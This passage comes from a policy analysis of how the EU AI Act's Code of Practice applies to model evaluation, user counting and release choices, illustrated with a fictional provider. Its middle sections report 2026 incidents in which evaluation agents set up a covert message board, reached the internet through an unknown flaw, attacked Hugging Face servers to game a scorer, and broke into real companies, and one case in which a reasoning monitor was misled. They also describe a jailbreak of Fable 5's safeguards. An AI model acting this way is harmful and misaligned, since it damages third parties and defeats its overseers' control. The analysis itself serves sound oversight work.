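Here a and b are constants for a given model and target, and every tenfold increase in tokens adds b to the score. If a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 14 steps with 100 million (invented figures), the formula predicts 18 steps with a billion. The line must flatten eventually, because the company network has only 32 steps, but a provider can't assume it will flatten just above the budget it tested.

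A related AISI study covered more kinds of task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that agents needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the cyber tasks, and 50 million for some of those. Success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the token budget grew from one million to ten million.

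Small token budgets make tests understate what models can do. AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because it needed more tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested broke in with fewer than 30 million tokens. A provider that capped its tests at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do it.

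These figures are probably too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the study, describes a deliberately simple method that used one common type of scaffold, larger token budgets and repeated attempts. It calls the results a conservative lower bound because better scaffolds can raise scores considerably. But more computing power helps with some tasks less than others. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose only weakly, possibly because the models lacked knowledge that longer thinking could not replace. The scaffold or the automated grading could also explain the result.

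The effect of a scaffold on a model's behaviour is less predictable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' safety scores when they answered questions directly and when they ran inside agent software. A scaffold that left the full question intact and aggregated the answers made almost no difference. But some scaffolds change the form of the question, and that alone can change the score a lot. One model scored 90% on a bias test with multiple-choice answers and 99% on the same questions without them.

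The direction of this effect varied by benchmark, and the choice of scoring rule could create or reverse a finding. The models also differed widely under the same scaffold, with a gap of 35.6 percentage points between Anthropic's Opus and Meta's Llama 4 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The fictional provider therefore can't apply a standard correction for agents to a chat score, and has to test its own model in the setups it cares about.

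### Typical setups or the strongest plausible one

Appendix 3.2 requires providers to assess both typical setups and the strongest plausible one, since most ordinary customers won't build the strongest setup they can, but misusers may. It does not specify how much of each to do, so a provider with a limited budget has to decide how to divide that budget between them.

Testing the model in its strongest setup gives an upper estimate of its abilities. If it can't break into a hospital's network with expert tools, a custom scaffold and 100 million tokens, it probably can't do so when built into a travel app. One result then applies to thousands of customers' products, and it remains useful when some customers add tools later.

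"Strongest" is hard to define because AISI found no plateau. The provider therefore has to choose a budget at which to stop, and what a plausible attacker could pay is a better basis for that choice than what is convenient for the testers. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. One way to set it is to use the log-linear pattern to estimate what another tenfold increase in tokens would add, then ask whether the risk would still be acceptable.

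An upper estimate of a model's ability doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. A hacking test may find nothing unusual in an AI travel agent that pays for the wrong flight, or in a chat app that worsens a user's distress. Tests in typical setups are better at finding such harms, and they include the safeguards that real users encounter.

For weapons and cyberattacks, where a few capable people can do great damage, providers should first test the model in the strongest plausible setup. They need that test anyway, because the Model Report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For harms that arise from ordinary use by many people, testing a handful of typical setups is more useful. Providers should run both kinds of test for loss of control, since a model may behave well in short supervised tasks but badly in long unsupervised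 ones.

Strong test setups are also dangerous to run. When a provider switches off a capable model's safeguards, gives it security tools and tells it to attack something, the test is itself a risky deployment. In the summer of 2026, two providers reported that such tests had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its test environment gave agents a computer with tools including a command line, a browser and the means to install software packages. It controlled network access separately, and agents fetched packages from an internal store instead of the internet. The models ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model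 that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the agents obtained both. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

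The agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to use the package store as a message board, because the store was not designed to keep its users apart. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the same store. OpenAI reports that they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Listing this tool as "package installation" would not have shown that the agents could use it to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

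The number of agents also mattered. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents had tasks that ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally made impossible, and these agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. An evaluation that runs one agent at a time would underestimate what such a group can do.

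OpenAI had some warning, because an internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 5 July the company took the compromised store offline, and two days later it resumed the cyber evaluations with new restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

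The evidence is strong on the number of agents and messages, since Wijk and colleagues had the message board's contents and about 1,300 full transcripts. It is weaker on motives. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their work focused on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

### Claude and the open internet

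*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. A misconfiguration had left the models with internet access, although their prompts said they had none. Each case involved a single copy of Claude at a time, working for roughly 10 to 34 hours without the cyber safeguards of the released products.

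Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on three of the cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

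Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. The models used basic methods that required no exceptional skill. Without the open connection, the exercise would have failed instead of leading to a break-in.

Access was only part of the cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but by September it had found two kinds of misbehaviour. The models interpreted evidence to justify carrying on, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in a separate AISI test, for which it was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment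 and security efforts* (2026).

How often the behaviour occurred depended heavily on the scenario. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have got online and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with similar flaws, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A few runs in a badly designed environment may therefore reveal more than thousands in well-designed ones.

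The OpenAI and Anthropic cases suggest including tasks that an agent cannot complete as intended. In both cases, agents faced such tasks and had more access than their developers realised. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. The fictional provider could add a booking that no permitted tool can complete to its travel-agent setup and see whether the model reports failure or tries to get around its limits.

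In all these cases, the provider or its testing partners set the conditions, and no integrator was involved. (Whether the AI Act covers harm from a provider's own tests is a separate question.) If OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged access in environments they had built or commissioned, the fictional provider should not rely heavily on a customer's description of what its agent can reach. It should ask how the customer enforces the limits and, for the largest integrators, whether anyone has tried to get past them.

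The incidents don't show how often agents would do such things in ordinary products, because the models were instructed to attack something and lacked their usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the cyber filters of its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face. These are the companies' own assessments, and they apply only where the safeguards are switched on.

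### How well the Code fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues, who examined how EU law deals with agents, call the Code's assessment rules comparatively comprehensive and adaptive because they combine evaluations, risk scenarios, outside testers and repeated reassessment. Providers must examine how a model behaves with tools and over sequences of actions, as well as how it answers single questions. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that any assessment before release can anticipate failures that emerge only in new surroundings or between several agents. The message board is a good example of such a failure, although OpenAI had seen an earlier version of it in May.

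They are more critical of the Code's safeguards. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, such as a question about how to make an illegal weapon, and less well when the harm builds up over many steps. A hijacked AI financial adviser could give advice that looks sensible in each conversation but steers its user towards bad decisions over several months.

Anthropic's experience partly supports this criticism. Its new monitors, which can block actions while an agent is running, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, so safeguards for long runs are possible. But another type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated.

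Gardhouse and colleagues find limits on access and gradual release more promising, but argue that these measures give providers no influence over how customers build agents once they have access. That holds for downloaded weights but is too strong for a model that its provider hosts. The Code's examples of safeguards include monitoring inputs and outputs, and the fictional provider can cut off an API customer whose agent misbehaves.

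Another gap is that the companies that make the tools are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate with the providers of high-risk systems. The package store in the OpenAI incident was Artifactory, a tool made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI reported one flaw in it to JFrog on 6 July, and two days later OpenAI's agents began to exploit another. When the fictional provider tests its model with third-party tools, it should assume that they also have undiscovered flaws and check what the model could reach through them.

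## Counting users

The number of people and businesses that use a model can help bring it into the systemic-risk class. Once a model is in the class, its provider has to assess user numbers as a possible source of risk. The classification rules refer to registered businesses and registered end-users, but the risk assessment needs a broader count because the Code also includes people who use the model inside other companies' products, often without knowing which model it is.

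### When user numbers can lead to designation

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. *Recital 111*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, describes the decision as an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII, so it doesn't depend on user count alone.

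Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. The annex sets no threshold for end-users.

The presumption is a crude measure of reach because it counts businesses established in the EU rather than the people they serve. A developer whose only customer is an American company with 20 million app users in Europe would not meet it, because that developer has no business users established in the EU. A developer that supplies 10,000 European firms would meet it, even if only one employee at each firm uses the model.

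The rules are less clear on whether reach alone could justify a designation. Recital 111 says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In an FAQ from late 2024, the European Commission wrote that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach. But Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and an article takes precedence over a recital or an FAQ.

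The Commission could designate a popular but mediocre model under Article 51, which allows designation for equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities. The provider could reply that none of the model's risks meets the definition of systemic risk, so it has nothing to assess. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating a model with many users and capabilities close to the frontier.

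### Who counts as a user

Neither Annex XIII nor the Code explains how to count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method. The Joint Research Centre published it as an external study that does not represent the Commission's position. The study is meant to help classify models, but providers can use the same method in their risk assessments.

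Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, meaning that they give it input and it responds. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers who call the model through an API, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger and colleagues argue that counting such indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of the major models and make the number useless to a regulator.

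This limit makes counting feasible, but it leaves out many of the people a model affects. If a recruiter uses the fictional provider's model to sort 500 job applications, the count includes the recruiter but not the applicants. The Code's item on user numbers has the same weakness because it refers only to business users and end-users. When integrators use the model to make decisions about other people, the provider should separately estimate how many such people there are.

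### Counting through apps and APIs

For an app that requires registration, Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time T, which they suggest setting at a month. N should be higher than one, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The choice of N can change the count a lot. If 1 million of the fictional app's 8 million monthly users sent a single message (an invented figure), setting N at one would reduce the count to 7 million.

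Some apps don't require registration. Their operators can count IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, but one person may use a different one at home, at work and on a phone.

Users are harder to count when they reach a model through an API. Röttger and colleagues would count the accounts that send more than N requests to the model. They prefer this to counting API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to identify itself, because one customer can create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model. Counting requests would be no better, since a single customer can send many. But the number of accounts can still be far lower than the number of users, because one account may belong to an app with millions of users.

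They propose collecting user numbers from every company that makes the model available through an API or an app. They call such a company a "model provider", but it may not be the model's provider under the AI Act, so "host" is clearer. Each host would report its EU users of each model every month, and the enforcement authority would add up the reports. The fictional provider would report its API accounts and its own app's users, and the company behind the travel app would report the travellers who use it.

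Small hosts would be exempt. Röttger and colleagues expect a plausible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of hosts to report. A separate threshold, perhaps in the millions, would determine when a model's reach counts towards its systemic risk. Nobody yet knows how many hosts there are or how many people they serve, so reporting could start several months before the authority sets either threshold. The study does not address whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand these reports.

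Adding up reports can count the same person more than once, because someone may use a model through two hosts, or through one host's app and API. An integrator's API account also adds one to the total on top of the integrator's own users. Röttger and colleagues think the overall effect is probably negligible but give no data on overlap. They are surely right about the API accounts, since adding 12,000 accounts to 13 million people changes the total by less than 0.1%. People who use the same model through several apps could change it much more, as in the fictional provider's case.

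Röttger and colleagues reject public information, such as downloads from Hugging Face, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, search volumes or news coverage, as a measure of reach, although it would be easier to use. These indicators reflect popularity, but can't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month or when that number fell. Models that can't be downloaded also have no download counts, and people can manipulate some of the other indicators.

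Survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT, but they probably don't know which version of which model answered them. The authority would also have to survey a large sample in every member state, perhaps monthly, to obtain numbers that most hosts already have.

### The fictional provider's numbers

The fictional provider's count depends heavily on where it stops:

| What the provider counts | EU users |
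|---|---|
| API accounts | 12,000 businesses |
| Its own app | 8 million people |
| Its own app and the three large integrators' apps | 8 to 13 million people |
| All of these and the other 11,997 business customers' products | Unknown, at least 8 million people |

The range in the third row comes from the overlap between the apps:

total = 8 million + 5 million − people who use both

If all 5 million users of the three integrators' apps also use the provider's own app, the total is 8 million. If none of them do, it is 13 million. If a survey of the integrators' users found that a fifth of them also used the provider's app, the overlap would be 1 million and the total 12 million. This calculation assumes that nobody uses more than one of the integrators' apps and that all four apps use only this model.

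The remaining customers could matter more than the overlap. If they averaged 200 users each, they would have 2.4 million users in total. At an average of 2,000, they would have 24 million, almost twice the number of known users.

The provider can narrow this down with its own traffic data. Suppose the three large apps account for 40% of API traffic, measured in tokens. If other customers' users were equally active, the remaining 60% would correspond to another 7.5 million people. This estimate is rough, because a company that processes a million old invoices overnight generates a lot of traffic with hardly any users. The provider should ask the customers with the most traffic how many users they have. Röttger and colleagues expect a few hosts to serve most users. If the same is true of the provider's customers, a few dozen answers would remove much of the uncertainty.

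The provider could then report a range to the AI Office, along with its assumptions about N, overlap and unknown customers. The figure of 12,000 API accounts would still be useful for comparison with the threshold in Annex XIII, but it would be almost no help in estimating how many people a fault in the model could affect.

### When other companies host the weights

If the fictional provider publishes its model's weights, it will lose part of this information. Its three largest customers could run the model on their own servers or buy access from a cheaper host. The provider's API traffic would then fall, and if it relied on its own accounts to count users, it would report a decline even though the number of people using the model had stayed the same or grown.

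Download numbers wouldn't reliably show how many people use a model. One download can supply an app with a million users, and a single company's automated software tests can download the model a thousand times. Some hosts will also offer fine-tuned copies under new names, so even a host with careful records may not connect them with the original model.

Monthly reports from hosts would recover much of the lost information. Röttger and colleagues designed their proposal to cover both open and closed models, including those that companies run privately for their employees. They leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because they don't expect such use to add up to the millions of users that would matter. Leaving these individuals out is reasonable when estimating the total, but the count then misses people whom no host can supervise, some of whom may have chosen to run the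 model themselves for that reason.

Without a reporting system, the provider must rely on cooperation. Before releasing the weights, it could ask the large hosts for monthly numbers, and afterwards it could look for products built on the model. Samwald and colleagues mention monitoring software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. These methods can reveal a popular app that the provider didn't know about, but they can't produce a reliable total.

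### Small effects on millions of people

Röttger and colleagues argue that wide use creates risks of its own. A chatbot influences what information its users see and in what form. The effect on one person may be tiny, but it can become a risk to society when millions of people use the same model.

Their main concern is bias. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation could sway some of its users, and one that relies on gender stereotypes in stories could reinforce those stereotypes. A model that favours American cultural norms could make European culture more uniform and serve minorities badly. They also mention misinformation, such as wrong answers about climate change.

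Suppose a political slant in the fictional model changes the opinion of one user in 1,000. That would be 20 people if the model had 20,000 users, and 13,000 people, all moved in the same direction, if it had 13 million. If the same 13 million people used many different models, some of the biases might cancel out.

Röttger and colleagues think these risks are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they are almost certain the harm is already happening, since people use the models widely and the harm doesn't require a malicious user. Their argument is plausible and a good reason to investigate the risk, but it is not yet an estimate of the risk's size, because they cite no measurements of how much a model's bias changes what its users believe.

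The fictional provider could start by asking its model the same political questions in several languages and checking for a consistent slant. This would measure the bias, but the provider would need studies with users to measure its effect on people. The Code suggests gathering information through methods such as surveys and community consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

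Röttger and colleagues stress that a model need not be highly capable to cause this kind of harm. This creates a legal difficulty, because a provider might argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument would be weaker if tests showed that the provider's more capable model was also more persuasive.

### How much the final Code says about reach

Röttger and colleagues found that reach was not prominent in the third draft of the Code. The four risks that the draft singled out all came from frontier capabilities, while risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination appeared in a separate list for "potential consideration". But the draft did mention user numbers as a source of risk, and most of its obligations were general enough to apply to risks from reach. For example, a Model Report could cover tests for bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

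This criticism largely holds for the final text. Of the four risks that every Signatory must treat as systemic, only harmful manipulation refers to large populations, and the Code describes it as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. An unintended political slant probably doesn't fit that description. The appendix on the nature of systemic risks lists dependence on reach as a contributing characteristic, while a link to high-impact capabilities is essential. Signatories must also define risk levels for the four mandatory risks in terms of capabilities, though they may add other measures.

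But the final Code makes it hard for a Signatory to ignore reach. When a Signatory lists the risks its model might pose, it must draw on examples that include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes. This requirement is firmer than the "potential consideration" that Röttger and colleagues quote from the draft. A Signatory may still conclude that none of these risks is systemic, but it must describe in its Model Report how it identified the risks.

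Under the Code's recitals, Signatories should also consider extrapolations of current adoption rates, so a count from the day of release is not enough. If the fictional provider expects its app's audience to double within a year, it should also consider the risks at 16 million users.

### A few malicious users

Who uses a model can matter more than how many people use it, since one group with a biological weapon could do more harm than slightly biased answers do to millions of people. The Code covers this possibility by listing "asymmetric impact", in which a small number of actors can cause disproportionate harm, as another contributing characteristic.

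Two rough formulas show the difference:

harm from ordinary use ≈ number of users × average harm per user

harm from misuse ≈ number of capable attackers × chance of success × harm per success

If the fictional provider lost half of its users, the harm from ordinary use would fall by about half, but the harm from misuse might not fall at all, since a determined attacker has more reason than most users to keep using the model. An unpopular model could attract more attackers than a popular one if it refused fewer requests. The objection is therefore right for weapons and cyberattacks, where a provider can't treat having few users as evidence of low risk.

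User numbers still affect misuse indirectly, because a larger user base makes attackers harder to find. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users each month. A provider with 13 million users would have to investigate about 13,000 false alarms a month to find perhaps a handful of real attackers, while a provider with 20,000 users would have only about 20 false alarms to check.

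Manipulation can involve either kind of harm. A chatbot that manipulates its own users does more damage the more users it has. But a political campaign could use a single account to write personalised messages to 5 million voters. Röttger and colleagues' method would count the campaign's staff but not the voters, who never interact with the model. In that case, the provider would learn more about the risk from the volume and content of one customer's output than from the model's total number of users.

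The objection fails for harms that need no attacker, such as a chat app that worsens its users' mental health. A provider therefore has to decide for each risk whether the number of users, capable attackers or people affected matters most.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU already counts users under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, search engines must publish their average monthly active users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million such users as "very large", which brings stricter duties.

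ChatGPT passed this threshold easily. Its search function had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported that it had 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026) put the figure at around 159 million by April 2026.

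On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can also search the web. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being.

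The figure of 185.6 million covers only ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search users are only part of the chatbot's EU audience. The figure also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. Because ChatGPT runs on more than one model, the total doesn't show how many people used each of them. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything other than DSA compliance.

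The DSA may nevertheless do more than the AI Act about the risks that Röttger and colleagues describe, at least for the largest services. It expressly requires them to assess effects on elections and well-being, while the Code largely leaves that assessment to the provider's judgement. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA assessment could extend to ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet decided this.

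The designation also gives approved outside researchers a right to request data from OpenAI. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same kind of right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. Similar studies of ChatGPT could supply some of the missing evidence on how a widely used model affects its users.

The fictional provider has no such duties under the DSA. Its own app has 8 million users, and the integrators' 5 million are users of other services. Even if the app counted as a search engine and grew as fast as ChatGPT's search function did between March 2025 and September 2026, it would have about 36 million users after 18 months, below the 45 million threshold. The provider's risk assessment under the AI Act would have to cover the effects on all of these users.

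## Choosing how to release and distribute the model

How a provider releases a model largely determines which users it can see and therefore count. The form of release also determines whether the provider can repair a weak safeguard, cut off a criminal or take the model back. Companies often use several forms at once. The fictional provider, for example, would keep its app and API if it published the weights.

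### How much control each option leaves

The table starts with the option that leaves the provider the most control.

| Form of release | See how people use the model | Change the safeguards | Cut off a user | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted customers | Yes, as far as the contract allows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's own app | Yes, within privacy law | Yes | Yes, but the user may open a new account | Yes |
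| Open API | Requests, but seldom the people behind them | Yes | A business customer, but not one of that customer's users | Yes |
| Resale through cloud platforms | Only what the contract provides for | Usually, with the platform's help | Usually through the platform | Yes, one platform at a time |
| Downloadable weights | No, apart from what hosts and users disclose | Only in new versions, which users may ignore | No | No, it can only remove its own copy |

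Even internal use carries risk, since a capable agent could damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use an early version widely. The company had never done this before. Under the Code, a Signatory must find a model's systemic risks acceptable before using the model internally or offering it to others.

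With an open API, the provider directly controls only its own customers' access. The fictional provider could close the travel app's account, but that would cut off every traveller who uses the app. To exclude one abusive traveller, it needs the app company's help.

When a cloud company resells the model, how much the provider can see of the model's use depends on the contract. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that passes through other companies' platforms, and uses the data to detect attacks spread over many requests. A provider can therefore make visibility a condition of resale, although Anthropic admits that the policy hurts its relations with customers.

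A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours, but it can exclude a particular group only if it knows who belongs to that group. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier, and the related model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but users of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

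None of this works for downloaded weights. The provider can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The provider can also forbid harmful uses in the licence, but must then find violators and sue them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

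### What the Code requires before and after release

Measure 5.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter requires safeguards that suit the model's release and distribution strategy and withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning. A filter on the fictional provider's servers can count as a safeguard for the API but not for published weights, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. The provider must therefore justify the two forms of release separately, and its Model Report must describe how the versions differ in safeguards and risk.

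Samwald and colleagues list staged access as an example of a safeguard. A provider can begin with vetted API users, admit more people as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights at first. The Code does not require staging, but a provider that publishes the weights on the first day cannot first learn from a smaller release, and would need other evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.2 requires the Signatory to take appropriate measures if the risks are not acceptable or will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. This is realistic for a hosted model. Once the weights are published, the provider can take down its own copy and ask large hosts to do the same, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

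An assessment made before publishing a model's weights therefore has to look further ahead than one made before offering an API. A better scaffold or a cheaper fine-tuning method may appear two years later, when the provider can no longer respond by tightening access. The Code already requires safety margins to allow for capability improvements after the assessment. For published weights, the margin should cover the whole period in which people are likely to use the model, though nobody can predict well how long that will be.

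Publishing the weights of a model already on the market almost certainly requires a new assessment. Under Measure 7.6, a Signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to think the justification for the model's release no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the Signatory must finish the update and the underlying assessment before making the change available. The fictional provider's existing justification relies on filters, account checks and monitoring, none of which would protect downloaded copies.

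Under Commitment 6, a Signatory must protect a model against theft and unauthorised access until it securely deletes the weights or makes them publicly available for download. Publishing the weights therefore ends this duty for that model. Guarding a file that anyone can copy would be pointless, but the provider must continue to protect its unreleased models.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. "Inferior" is hard to define when one model is better at programming and another at virology. A cautious provider would claim the exemption only if a public model were better than its own in every area that matters for its own model's systemic risks.

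### No open-source exemption for systemic-risk models

The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from certain duties. A provider qualifies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for integrators, or appoint an authorised representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

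Articles 53 and 54 exclude models with systemic risk from these exemptions. Publishing the weights would therefore not change the fictional provider's statutory duties, whatever licence it chose. A developer whose model took 10^24 FLOP to train could benefit from the exemptions, unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

### Staged access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

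Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 are an example of staged access. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In its tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that this ability would help defenders, but would also help attackers if everyone had access. It therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

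Anthropic restricted the model's release largely because of its cyber abilities. Its safety policy did not require the restriction. The company thought the risk of catastrophe from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic said it released the model because its new safeguards were robust enough. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Such requests go to a weaker model instead, which happened in fewer than 5%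 of sessions.

Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could offer one set of weights at two levels of access, which is possible only while the provider decides who gets which version.

Most of the evidence for the safeguards at launch came from the company. Testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

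Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and this led to the order of 12 June. Anthropic considered the finding minor but trained another classifier, which it reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic applied it to all users when the model returned, less than three weeks after the order. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have made anyone install the classifier.

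The episode is good evidence that hosting lets a provider repair safeguards. It is weaker evidence on whether nine weeks was long enough for defenders. Anthropic made wider release conditional on its safeguards being strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, not on software companies having repaired a certain share of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A provider that stages access to give others time should decide in advance how it will check whether they have used that time.

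### The case for open weights

People who have a model's weights can use and change it without the provider's permission. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones without a signal. Researchers can inspect an open model's internal workings, alter them and repeat an experiment later on the same version. An API provider may not let researchers inspect or alter the model's internal workings, and may retire the version before they can repeat the experiment.

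Open weights also let companies compete to host the same model, which can lower prices. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* cites a Hugging Face report from autumn 2026 that found open models were two to five months behind the best closed ones and cost a tenth as much. It lists GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $4.40 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50.

The wider economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies cover advanced open-weight models, so they infer a benefit from research on related forms of openness. One European Commission study from 2021 estimated that such openness contributed €65–95 billion a year to EU GDP. The estimate predates today's models and is only a rough guide to what they might add.

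For Europe, the main benefit of open models may be independence from a few foreign suppliers. In June, a US government order cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, and European companies lost the model for nearly three weeks without any say in the decision. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. A company running downloaded weights on its own servers could have kept working. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could also have switched to a rival. The episode is a good reason for Europe to have capable open models, but not for every provider to publish its most capable one.

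### The case against open weights

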